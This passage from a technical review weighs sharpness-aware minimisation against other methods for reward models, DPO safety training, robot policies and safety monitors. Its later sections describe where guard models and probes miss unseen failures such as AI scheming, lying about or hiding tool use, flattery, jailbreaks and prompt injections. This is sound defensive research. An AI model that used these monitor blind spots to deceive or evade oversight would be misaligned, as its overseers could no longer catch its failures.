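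Wang, Ma and colleagues report in *Q-SAM* that plain SAM often makes this kind of training unstable. Their version uses bounds on the value estimates to give more weight to the examples best suited to SAM, and improved results across several datasets and algorithms. A reward model's labels don't change during training, so it wouldn't have this particular problem. Q-SAM's gains are therefore only indirect evidence about reward models.

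### Remedies tested on unseen preferences

Other changes to reward-model training already have the direct tests that SAM lacks. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that a reward model's new final layer begins with random weights. Training it can distort the useful features that the language model learned in pretraining. Their method, GRM, keeps the original text-generating layer alongside the new one and trains both on the same features:

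total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred responses.

Yang and colleagues trained on one large preference collection and tested on new pairs from it and on two other datasets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

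| Training method | Training pairs | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM helped more on the unseen datasets than on the familiar one. With 40,000 pairs, it did better on both unseen datasets than ordinary training did with 400,000. With 400,000 pairs, freezing the pretrained features and training only a new final part gave the lowest accuracy on both unseen datasets, so the features do need some adjustment.

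The benefit for safety judgements was less consistent. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a seven-billion-parameter GRM trained on 40,000 pairs reached 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for ordinary training. With 400,000 pairs, GRM reached 86.3 per cent and ordinary training 86.7 per cent.

A more recent method uses the prompt, which LeVine and colleagues' reward model made little use of. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. A large error suggests that the response has little to do with the request, and the method uses this signal when training the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. Because a proper refusal in safety data can look off-topic, the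 method leaves out the signal when the preferred response seems much less related to the prompt than the rejected one.

Yang and colleagues also ran the harder test on GRM. The gold judge was a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on the whole preference collection, and the models under test were trained on only 20,000 pairs labelled by that judge. When the models picked the best of up to 405 responses, the seven-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy's apparent reward rose with both reward models, but its gold score rose only with GRM and fell with the ordinary one.

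## Does it help when preferences are trained directly into a language model?

SAM seems to help a little. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained a language model on safety preferences, then tested it on harmful prompts from other sources. After ordinary training, it gave unsafe responses to 28.8 per cent of them, and SAM lowered this to 26.8 per cent. Two changes unrelated to flatness helped far more. Adding scores from a reward model lowered the figure to 17.3 per cent, and a different training loss lowered it to 3.7 per cent.

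These experiments start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Because the trained model writes responses instead of labelling them, researchers count its unsafe responses, its refusals, or its wins against another model's responses. These counts don't measure how accurately a classifier or reward model would judge unfamiliar text.

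### DPO's loss and its implicit reward

DPO starts with two copies of a language model. Training changes one copy and leaves the other, the reference model, fixed. The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels when DPO compares two responses. DPO puts these rewards into the same Bradley-Terry loss that reward models use:

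−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The two copies start out identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 10. With β = 0.1, the rewards become 0.2 and −1.0, and the loss falls to 0.26.

The loss would also be 0.26 if the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 5 and that of the rejected response fell by 17. The preferred response would then be about 150 times less likely than before training. DPO can therefore reach a low loss while making the preferred response less likely.

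Because of its implicit reward, a DPO model could also serve as a reward model, and researchers could test whether it ranks unfamiliar pairs correctly. Luo and colleagues come closest to this test. Their output-layer version of SAM, logits-SAM, gave higher accuracy on evaluation data from UltraFeedback, but their training data came from the same preference collection.

### Perturbing only the neurons linked to safety

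Yang and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAM flattens too much. It perturbs every weight, including those unrelated to safety, which might remove flexibility the model needs on new kinds of prompt. Their method, ShaPO, perturbs only a small group of neurons.

To find the group of neurons, ShaPO trains a linear probe to separate safe from unsafe responses using the language model's final-layer activations. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. When a candidate neuron is active, it adds its own output vector to the activations. ShaPO ranks the neurons by how closely their vectors line up with the probe's direction or its opposite, and keeps the top 1 per cent.

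SAM's uphill step then changes only the weights of these neurons, while the downhill step still updates the whole model. ShaPO uses the perturbed gradient on every fifth step and the ordinary gradient on the others.

The ranking seems to find sensitive neurons. Perturbing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5 per cent of all neurons, accounted for over 80 per cent of the total worst-case rise in loss, while perturbing the same number of random neurons accounted for much less.

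But limiting the perturbation to fewer weights also makes it larger for those weights. Suppose the gradient is 3 for a safety-related weight and 4 for another weight. With ρ = 0.1, ordinary SAM moves them by 0.06 and 0.08, while ShaPO moves the first by 0.1 and doesn't move the second. A fair comparison would tune ρ separately for each method, and the paper doesn't give the values it used.

ShaPO comes in two versions. ShaPO-T keeps a DPO-style loss. ShaPO-R also uses a reward model R, which replaces the fixed label for each pair with a target probability:

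t = σ( 10 × [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)] )

The target is 0.73 if the reward model scores the preferred response 0.1 higher than the rejected one, and 0.27 if it scores the preferred response 0.1 lower, so the target can contradict the original label.

### How much of the improvement comes from flatness

Yang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of response pairs labelled for safety, and tested on four other collections. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, and HarmBench contains prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. SaladBench contains indirect or multi-step requests with hidden harmful intent. The fourth is the safety part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data.

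The measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response according to a judge model. Yang and colleagues used two judges, MD-Judge and a safety classifier from NVIDIA. These are the results in per cent for LLaMA-3-8B, with the four unfamiliar collections averaged:

| Training | Familiar prompts (MD-Judge) | Unfamiliar prompts (MD-Judge) | Unfamiliar prompts (NVIDIA) |
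|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.57 | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| DPO, random neurons perturbed | 26.89 | 28.56 | 16.87 |
| DPO, all weights perturbed (ordinary SAM) | 25.56 | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| DPO, safety neurons perturbed | 27.32 | 26.31 | 14.12 |
| DPO and reward model | 18.42 | 17.33 | 7.02 |
| DPO, reward model, safety neurons perturbed | 16.32 | 15.98 | 6.26 |
| Dr.DPO | 4.39 | 3.72 | 0.45 |
| Dr.DPO and reward model | 3.38 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
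| Dr.DPO, reward model, safety neurons perturbed | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.09 |

With plain DPO, perturbing the safety neurons lowered attack success on unfamiliar prompts by 2.5 points, as measured by MD-Judge. Ordinary SAM lowered it by 2.0 points, so targeting the safety neurons added only half a point. The reward model lowered attack success by 11.5 points, and perturbing the safety neurons as well lowered it by another 1.4 points.

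On familiar prompts, perturbing the safety neurons made the model slightly worse, according to the same judge. A benefit that appears only on unfamiliar prompts would fit the conjecture by Cha and colleagues that flatness helps more when the domain changes. But the differences are small, and the paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. Most of the percentages for familiar prompts are consistent with a test set of 798 prompts, in which case the drop would be six extra unsafe responses.

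The paper's headline results look much better than the plain DPO rows. Averaged over both judges, attack success on unfamiliar prompts is 22.85 per cent for DPO, 1.37 per cent for ShaPO-T and 0.70 per cent for ShaPO-R. The ShaPO-R figure matches the last row of the table, so its base loss is Dr.DPO, a version of DPO that guards against unreliable data by optimising for the worst case among preference distributions close to the training data. Dr.DPO alone lowers attack success to 2.09 per cent. The ShaPO-T figure must also come from a base loss other than plain DPO, because perturbing the safety neurons with plain DPO gives an average of about 20 per cent.

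At these low rates, a few responses make a large relative difference. HarmBench scores move in steps of half a point, which implies 200 prompts. MD-Judge classified four responses from Dr.DPO and one from each version of ShaPO as unsafe on HarmBench.

The largest gain over Dr.DPO was on an older and smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, where attack success was 23.9 per cent with Dr.DPO and 7.7 per cent with ShaPO-T. ShaPO-T uses no reward model, so if it was built on Dr.DPO here too, this is the study's best evidence that flatness helps. But the detailed comparison in the table covers only LLaMA-3-8B, so we can't check how much ordinary SAM would have lowered attack success on Pythia.

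ShaPO also took more computation. Training LLaMA-3-8B took 46 minutes with the DPO methods, 89 with ShaPO-T and 99 with ShaPO-R. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, so the comparison doesn't show how well DPO or Dr.DPO would have performed with the extra time.

The judges add further uncertainty. Before any safety training, LLaMA-3-8B had an attack success rate on HarmBench of 87.5 per cent according to MD-Judge and 23.5 per cent according to NVIDIA's classifier. The judges are themselves safety classifiers working on unfamiliar text. The low rates also don't show whether the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

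Yang and colleagues also measured the largest curvature along the safety-related weights, which was 15.0 for DPO, 9.5 for Dr.DPO and 6.2 for ShaPO-T. The flatter models won more comparisons on safety. Dr.DPO lowered the curvature without perturbing the weights. ShaPO also produced the largest gaps between preferred and rejected responses in training. Larger gaps alone lower the curvature of this kind of loss, as they do for a linear probe, so greater confidence may explain some of the flatness.

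Another experiment tested the methods with up to 40 per cent of the training labels swapped. ShaPO-R had the highest win rate at every noise level, but its reward model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF before the labels were swapped, so it could still identify the right answer. ShaPO-T did not have this advantage and still did better than DPO and its other variants, which is consistent with SAM's benefit for image classifiers trained on wrong labels.

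### When DPO makes the preferred response less likely

Luo and colleagues instead use SAM to reduce likelihood displacement, also called the squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response. The loss allows this, as the example with β = 0.1 showed, and the way a language model assigns probabilities can cause it.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses. The most likely has a probability of 70 per cent, the preferred one 20 per cent and the rejected one 10 per cent. Consider only the part of the update that pushes the rejected response down. With a learning rate of 1, it lowers that response's score by 0.9 and raises the other two by their current probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. The most likely response gains so much that the preferred one loses probability too:

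| | Most likely | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary update | 83.2% | 14.4% | 2.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 84.5% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| SAM, ρ = −0.5 | 81.5% | 15.7% | 2.8% |

In safety training, the most likely response could be a harmful one that isn't in the training pair. Luo and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues, who found that displacement can make models refuse harmful requests less often.

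The last two rows of the table show why the sign of ρ matters. Luo and colleagues' theory treats the rejected response as a correct label with loss −log p, then uses a negative learning rate to unlearn it. A positive ρ first moves uphill on this loss, making the rejected response even less likely. The gradient is larger there, so the update is larger and squeezes the preferred response more. A negative ρ first makes the rejected response more likely, which reduces the gradient and the size of the update.

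In practice, a single positive ρ works for both responses, because DPO code keeps the learning rate positive and puts the minus sign in the loss. The rejected response therefore contributes +log p to the loss, and moving uphill on that term makes the rejected response more likely, as a negative ρ does in the theory.

The proof covers a single small step in a model with fixed features, and the part about the labelled response also requires two responses to hold most of the probability. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the results were consistent with the proof. SAM raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones and stopped the most likely responses from becoming even more likely. The slower fall could be a drawback in safety training, where the rejected response is often the harmful one.

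With fixed features, a weight change matters only through its effect on the output scores, so perturbing the output layer is enough. This lets logits-SAM avoid most of the overhead of full SAM.

### What logits-SAM improved

Logits-SAM raised most scores by a few points. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-5-mini rated the DPO model's responses above the dataset's preferred ones in 56.4 per cent of comparisons, and logits-SAM raised this to 60.5. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 34.8 to 36.6 per cent. For Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 19.0 to 23.1 per cent, and the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1 to 13.9 per cent. Logits-SAM also improved two other preference-training methods, SLiC-HF and CPO, on every test.

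These gains depend on choosing ρ well. Luo and colleagues tried three values for each method and reported the result for one. On Reddit summaries, the other two gave win rates of 34.0 and 29.9 per cent against the preferred summaries, both lower than DPO alone. The tables have no error bars. Logits-SAM reached a somewhat flatter solution on Mistral-7B, with total curvature about 11 per cent lower.

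The safety test used Gemma-2B-IT and prompts from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests. The original model refused 72.3 per cent of the test prompts. DPO lowered this to 70.8 per cent, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4. Filtering the data with CHES, which removes training pairs likely to cause displacement, gave 78.5 per cent without logits-SAM and 87.7 with it. The percentages fit a test set of 65 prompts, so logits-SAM led to three more refusals with DPO alone and six more with CHES.

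None of these experiments was designed to measure performance under distribution shift. The SorryBench test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 use prompts from sources other than UltraFeedback, but there is no matching measurement on UltraFeedback prompts, so we can't tell whether logits-SAM helps more or less when the prompts change.

### Policies in simulated robots

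Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of shift, though in a very different setting. Lee and Yoon, whose work introduced flat maxima of reward in a policy's weights, trained simulated robots to run or hop. They then changed the robots' bodies, the ground or the precision of their movements. The table gives the average reward before and after each change, for PPO with and without SAM:

| Change at test time | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
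|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in actions | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

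SAM gave higher rewards in every column, before and after the change. The effect was largest for Walker2d with a heavier torso, where ordinary PPO lost 84 per cent of its reward and PPO with SAM lost none. Each experiment used five random seeds. RARL, an older method that trains against an adversary, also did well with the heavier torso but lost more reward than SAM when friction fell.

The benefit doesn't closely match the amount of flattening. SAM reduced the largest curvature from about 15,200 to 276 for HalfCheetah, but only from 131 to 81 for Hopper. Yet with a heavier torso, Hopper lost about half its reward under PPO and none with SAM.

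Mass and friction vary smoothly, and the robot's task stays the same. In theory, flatness is most likely to help under these conditions. A language model's prompts can change more abruptly, for example when an attacker switches to a new language.

Lee and Yoon also added random noise to the reward during training and measured the true reward afterwards. On Walker2d, the noise lowered the true reward by 2,576 points for PPO and by 894 for PPO with SAM. This noise averages to zero, unlike a reward model's consistent bias towards long answers, so the result may not carry over to training against an imperfect reward model.

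### Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies the idea to language models that learn mathematics from automatically checked answers. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like the training method Ono and colleagues used, reinforces answers that score above the average of several answers to the same problem.

GRPO tends to concentrate a model's outputs on a few solution methods that already work. The model then gets more problems right on the first attempt (Pass@1), but may solve fewer when it has 256 attempts and needs only one correct answer (Pass@256). Kim and colleagues call this narrowing of outputs distribution sharpening. They argue that SAM reduces it by reducing the sharpness of the loss around the model's weights, though their proof assumes that SAM's correction outweighs the terms they leave out.

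Plain SAM worked badly here. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised average Pass@256 by 1.5 points but cut Pass@1 by more than a third. Kim and colleagues needed three adjustments to recover most of the loss:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.2% | 63.1% |
| GRPO with SAM | 9.8% | 64.6% |
| With SAM, radius shrinking over time | 13.8% | 65.5% |
| With SAM, gradients centred on zero | 11.6% | 64.7% |
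| With SAM, radius smaller when few answers are correct | 15.5% | 65.8% |
| With SAM and all three adjustments | 15.0% | 67.5% |

In a separate run with a smaller model, the training reward collapsed to zero when SAM's radius stayed fixed. SAM usually uses a fixed radius, so adding it to reinforcement learning unchanged could cause the same failure.

Over three seeds, the full method raised average Pass@256 from 64.8 to 67.3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals, about three points either side, overlap. The combined evidence is stronger, because Pass@256 rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of two models and three versions of GRPO. A SAM step took 90.6 seconds, compared with 90.2 for an ordinary step, presumably because generating the answers takes most of the time.

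Kim and colleagues describe the mathematics tests as in-domain. They also report a "cross-domain" test on programming, but they trained and tested that model on different parts of the same programming dataset, MBPP, so neither kind of test shows how a flatter model handles an unfamiliar task. On the programming test, the full method raised Pass@256 from GRPO's 85.6 per cent to 89.6 and lowered Pass@1 from 56.7 to 54.5.

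More varied outputs may also be less desirable in safety training. A mathematics model succeeds if one of its 256 answers is right, but a safe model must not give even one harmful response. If 1 per cent of its responses to a prompt are harmful, an attacker who asks 256 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one. Kim and colleagues argue that their method spreads probability only among correct answers and still suppresses wrong ones. Nobody appears to have checked whether it also suppresses harmful responses.

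*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) also starts from flatness, but it reduces the influence of unlikely tokens instead of perturbing the weights, because these tokens tend to produce large gradients. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 42 to 63 per cent with a three-billion-parameter model. Flat-RLVR tries to preserve rare correct solutions, which often contain such unlikely tokens, so the two methods could have opposite effects on the variety of a model's answers.

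## Does it help safety classifiers and monitors catch unfamiliar failures?

Researchers do not seem to have published any test of SAM-trained guard models, toxicity classifiers or harm probes on unfamiliar datasets. The closest trial used fake-speech detectors, where SAM lowered the average error rate from 17.5 to 16.0 per cent. Language-model monitors fail in several ways on unfamiliar data, and SAM could plausibly reduce only some of these failures.

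### Failures missing from the training data

Developers train commercial guard models on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to these models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations, then testing them on seven kinds of failure they had kept out of the training data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

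They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that it flagged. They also tried adding two OOD detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it is harmful. The first uses the perplexity of a language model trained on the safe conversations, which is high when the model predicts the new text badly. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's activations on a new conversation are from their average on the safe conversations, relative to the usual spread in each direction.

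The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detectors' score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the unseen failures. The table gives recall in per cent for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, they also trained the guard model on the six other kinds of failure.

| Failure | Guard model | With both OOD detectors | Trained on the six others |
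|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | – |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3 | 39.2 | 51.8 |

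Recall on the unseen failures alone rose from 31 to 39 per cent. The paper's headline rise, from 39 to 45 per cent, is an average that also includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

The detectors helped a small guard model about as much as making it 20 times larger. A Qwen guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3 per cent alone and 36.7 per cent with both detectors, while one with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0 per cent alone. These averages again include familiar conversations. The benefit varied between models, and both detectors together added only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model.

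OOD detectors also flag harmless conversations that happen to be unusual. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the flag rate to 98.4 per cent. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data lowered the rate to 7.6 per cent without reducing recall.

More varied training data raised recall more than the detectors did, although some of the gain came from failures that resembled each other, such as the two kinds of deception about tools. Even with this data, the guard model caught only 2 per cent of insecure code.

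An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their scores were so similar. Weight averaging may not help either, if its benefit comes mainly from combining models that make different mistakes.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Many safety classifiers have near-perfect published scores because their training and test prompts come from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect in linear probes, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include jailbreaks, harmful requests, ordinary questions and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails that an AI agent reads.

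Fomin compared an ordinary split with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which follows DomainBed's procedure but treats each dataset as a domain. Fomin measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 with the ordinary split and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The share of positive-negative pairs that the probes ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Across four language models, ROC-AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

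The drop varied widely between datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5 per cent when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4 per cent when it didn't. On Safeguard, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent. Results also varied with the monitored model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent of its attacks, and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

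Part of the problem is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can do well on these by recognising a dataset's format, such as the layout of the Enron emails, without learning anything about attacks. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since another linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89 per cent accuracy.

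Removing the directions that identify the dataset didn't solve the problem, because they overlap with the ones that indicate harm. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of prompt injections, fell by 34 on another and fell by 1.75 on average. Fomin tried seven remedies in all, including weighting some examples more heavily and training the features so that they don't identify a prompt's dataset, but didn't try SAM. The remedies' effects on average accuracy ranged from this 1.75-point loss to a 0.7-point gain.

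Finished guard models also do worse on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them on public and newly written prompts. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, and the model with the best overall score lost more than half its accuracy. Some of the public prompts may have been in the models' training data. The new prompts were also nearly all harmful, and many disguised the request as business or research, so they may simply have been harder.

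### When the monitored model changes

A probe can also fail on familiar prompts if the developer updates the underlying language model, because the same prompt then produces different activations. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a toxicity classifier trained on a language model's last-token activations, scaled to length 1. They added random noise to the scaled activations without retraining the classifier. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate lowered ROC-AUC from 85 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

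Sahoo and colleagues say this noise changes the embedding's direction by about 1 degree, but random noise adds up across coordinates. With 896 coordinates, its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, a large change. The experiment doesn't show how far a real update would move the embeddings.

Another result is hard to explain. In one version of the test, the researchers added the same vector to every embedding, which should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. ROC-AUC depends only on that order, yet it again fell to around 50 per cent.

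As the classifier failed, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80 per cent confident in 72 per cent of its mistakes. A system that passes only uncertain cases to a larger model would miss most of these mistakes.

SAM trains a probe to tolerate small changes to its weights, but an update to the language model changes the probe's input, so SAM doesn't necessarily help the probe tolerate an update. Suppose the activations h have length 10, the probe's weights w have length 1, and the score w · h is 1. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has length 1 for the activations and 0.1 for the weights. If training makes w three times as long, the score becomes 3, and the weights can move by 0.3 before the score reaches zero. The activations can still move by only 1, so the probe is flatter but no better at tolerating an update.

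A direct defence would be to perturb the activations during training. The worst change of length r lowers every margin by r‖w‖. This penalty grows with ‖w‖, so training can't shrink it by making the probe more confident, as it can with SAM's penalty. Retraining is simpler still, because the developer can run the old labelled prompts through the updated model and fit a new probe, with no new labels and little computation.

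The distinction between changing weights and changing inputs is less clear for a whole guard model. Changing an early layer's weights also changes the activations that reach later layers, so SAM trains those later layers to tolerate some changes in their input.

### Which of these failures could SAM reduce?

SAM is most likely to help when the harm is familiar and only its form is new. Many jailbreaks fit this description because they put an ordinary harmful request in an unusual format. The guard model in MOOD already caught 46 per cent of jailbreaks.

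Sharpness-aware minimisation is much less likely to help classifiers catch insecure code and deception about tools. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model and found that familiar safe and unsafe conversations lay mostly along a single line. Flattering and controlling responses were also near this line, but insecure code and deception about tools were far from it. Nothing in the training data indicates that such conversations are unsafe, so a model at a flat minimum can classify every training example correctly and still miss them.

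SAM is also poorly suited to removing the dataset cues that Fomin found, because they predict the labels throughout the training data. The violent wording in the earlier example of two probes did the same, and the probe that relied on it was the flatter one. SAM also cannot resolve differences in how datasets define harm.

### SAM on detectors of fake speech

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*, ran the kind of trial that is missing for guard models. They trained seven detectors on about 25,000 clean English recordings, with Adam and separately with SAM, using three random seeds. They then tested each detector on eight other sets of recordings.

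Their measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the average over the seven detectors:

| Test set | Main difference from the training data | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Mostly new methods of faking speech | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | Compression and transmission effects | 4.2% | 3.0% |
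| ASVspoof 2021 DF | Over 100 methods of faking, compression | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Fake-or-Real | Fakes from many public sources | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| In-the-Wild | Uncontrolled recording conditions | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| WaveFake | Different fakes, some in Japanese | 25.1% | 24.1% |
| ADD 2022 | Chinese speech | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| SpoofCeleb | Other speakers and methods of faking | 38.2% | 36.0% |

SAM had the lower error rate in 47 of the 56 combinations of detector and test set, which is the most consistent evidence that it helps a detector on unfamiliar data. It removed about a third of the errors on ASVspoof 2019, the test set most like the training data, but less than a tenth on each of the last four sets. Huang and colleagues say that the largest improvements came on very different test sets. This is true of some of those sets when improvement is measured in percentage points, but the pattern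 is closer to the opposite when it is measured as a share of the errors.

The benefit also shrank as pretraining improved. For AASIST, the one detector trained from scratch, SAM lowered the average error rate from 29.6 to 25.6 per cent. For the two detectors built on XLS-R, which was pretrained on speech in many languages, SAM lowered the average only from 9.8 to 9.5 per cent. Guard models also start from heavily pretrained models, so the XLS-R result is probably the better guide to them. Individual results varied widely. On WaveFake, SAM raised the error rates of both detectors built on the base version of Wav2Vec 2.0, another pretrained speech model, by more than 6 percentage points.

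Huang and colleagues also found that sharper detectors tended to have higher error rates, with Kendall correlations between 0.32 and 0.72. But they measured sharpness on the labelled test recordings, and a developer who has those labels can measure the errors directly. The comparison also mixes architectures. A pretrained detector was both flatter and more accurate than AASIST, so pretraining could account for some of the correlation.

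Fake speech is an easier case than harmful text in that a recording is either real or fake, and that label means the same thing in every dataset.

### When SAM stops a probe from learning

In *Beyond Semantic Priors*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used SAM to train something closer to a harm probe, linear classifiers that detect altered faces from the features of a frozen CLIP model. With SAM's recommended radius of 0.05, the classifiers learned to detect three kinds of forgery perfectly. On a fourth, NeuralTextures, the classifier did no better than guessing until the researchers lowered the radius to 0.01.

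The three easier kinds included crude face swaps with visible flaws. NeuralTextures makes subtle changes that people can't see, and CLIP's final layers retain little information about them. Liu and colleagues argue that the gradient is then weak and noisy, so SAM's uphill step overwhelms it. They show that SAM's update still points downhill on average if

ρ < ‖∇L‖ / λ

where ∇L is the gradient over all the training data and λ is the largest curvature. With a gradient of length 0.2 and a curvature of 10, for example, the limit is 0.02, below the usual radius.

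This condition guarantees the update points downhill, but breaking it doesn't mean training will fail. For a linear probe trained on the whole dataset at once, the loss is bowl-shaped, so the update points downhill at any radius. The failure therefore probably depends on the noise from small batches, which Si and Yun showed can stop SAM from reaching a minimum even on bowl-shaped losses.

Liu and colleagues report that SAM improved generalisation at radii too small to cause the collapse. They still treat the collapse as a sign of poor features, and their main remedy is to add information from CLIP's earlier layers. A probe monitoring for subtle deception could collapse in the same way if the activations it reads carry only a faint signal. A developer who tried SAM at its default radius might then wrongly conclude that the probe can't detect deception at all.

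### Training an OOD detector with SAM

Since OOD detectors raised recall on MOOD, SAM might also help indirectly by improving these detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*. They made artificial outliers by shuffling the patches and colour channels of ordinary photographs, then trained the classifier for 50 steps to be less confident about them. They applied SAM's perturbation only to the loss on the outliers, and only to the normalisation layers.

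The measure is the share of outliers that the system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of normal images. With a standard detection score based on the classifier's outputs, the method lowered this share from 71 to 46 per cent on average across four sets of outliers. The share fell most on images of textures, from 81 to 31 per cent, perhaps because shuffled photographs look like textures.

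These figures compare the full method against no fine-tuning, so they combine the effect of SAM with that of the artificial outliers. Fine-tuning with SAM led to only slightly flatter minima than ordinary fine-tuning, with sharpness of 2.06 versus 2.13 in one network.

The argument for SAM here also assumes that real outliers differ only slightly from the artificial ones. That may be reasonable for photographs, but the equivalent of a shuffled photograph is less clear for scheming or insecure code. MOOD's detectors avoid this problem because they train only on safe conversations.

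### Guard models that forget

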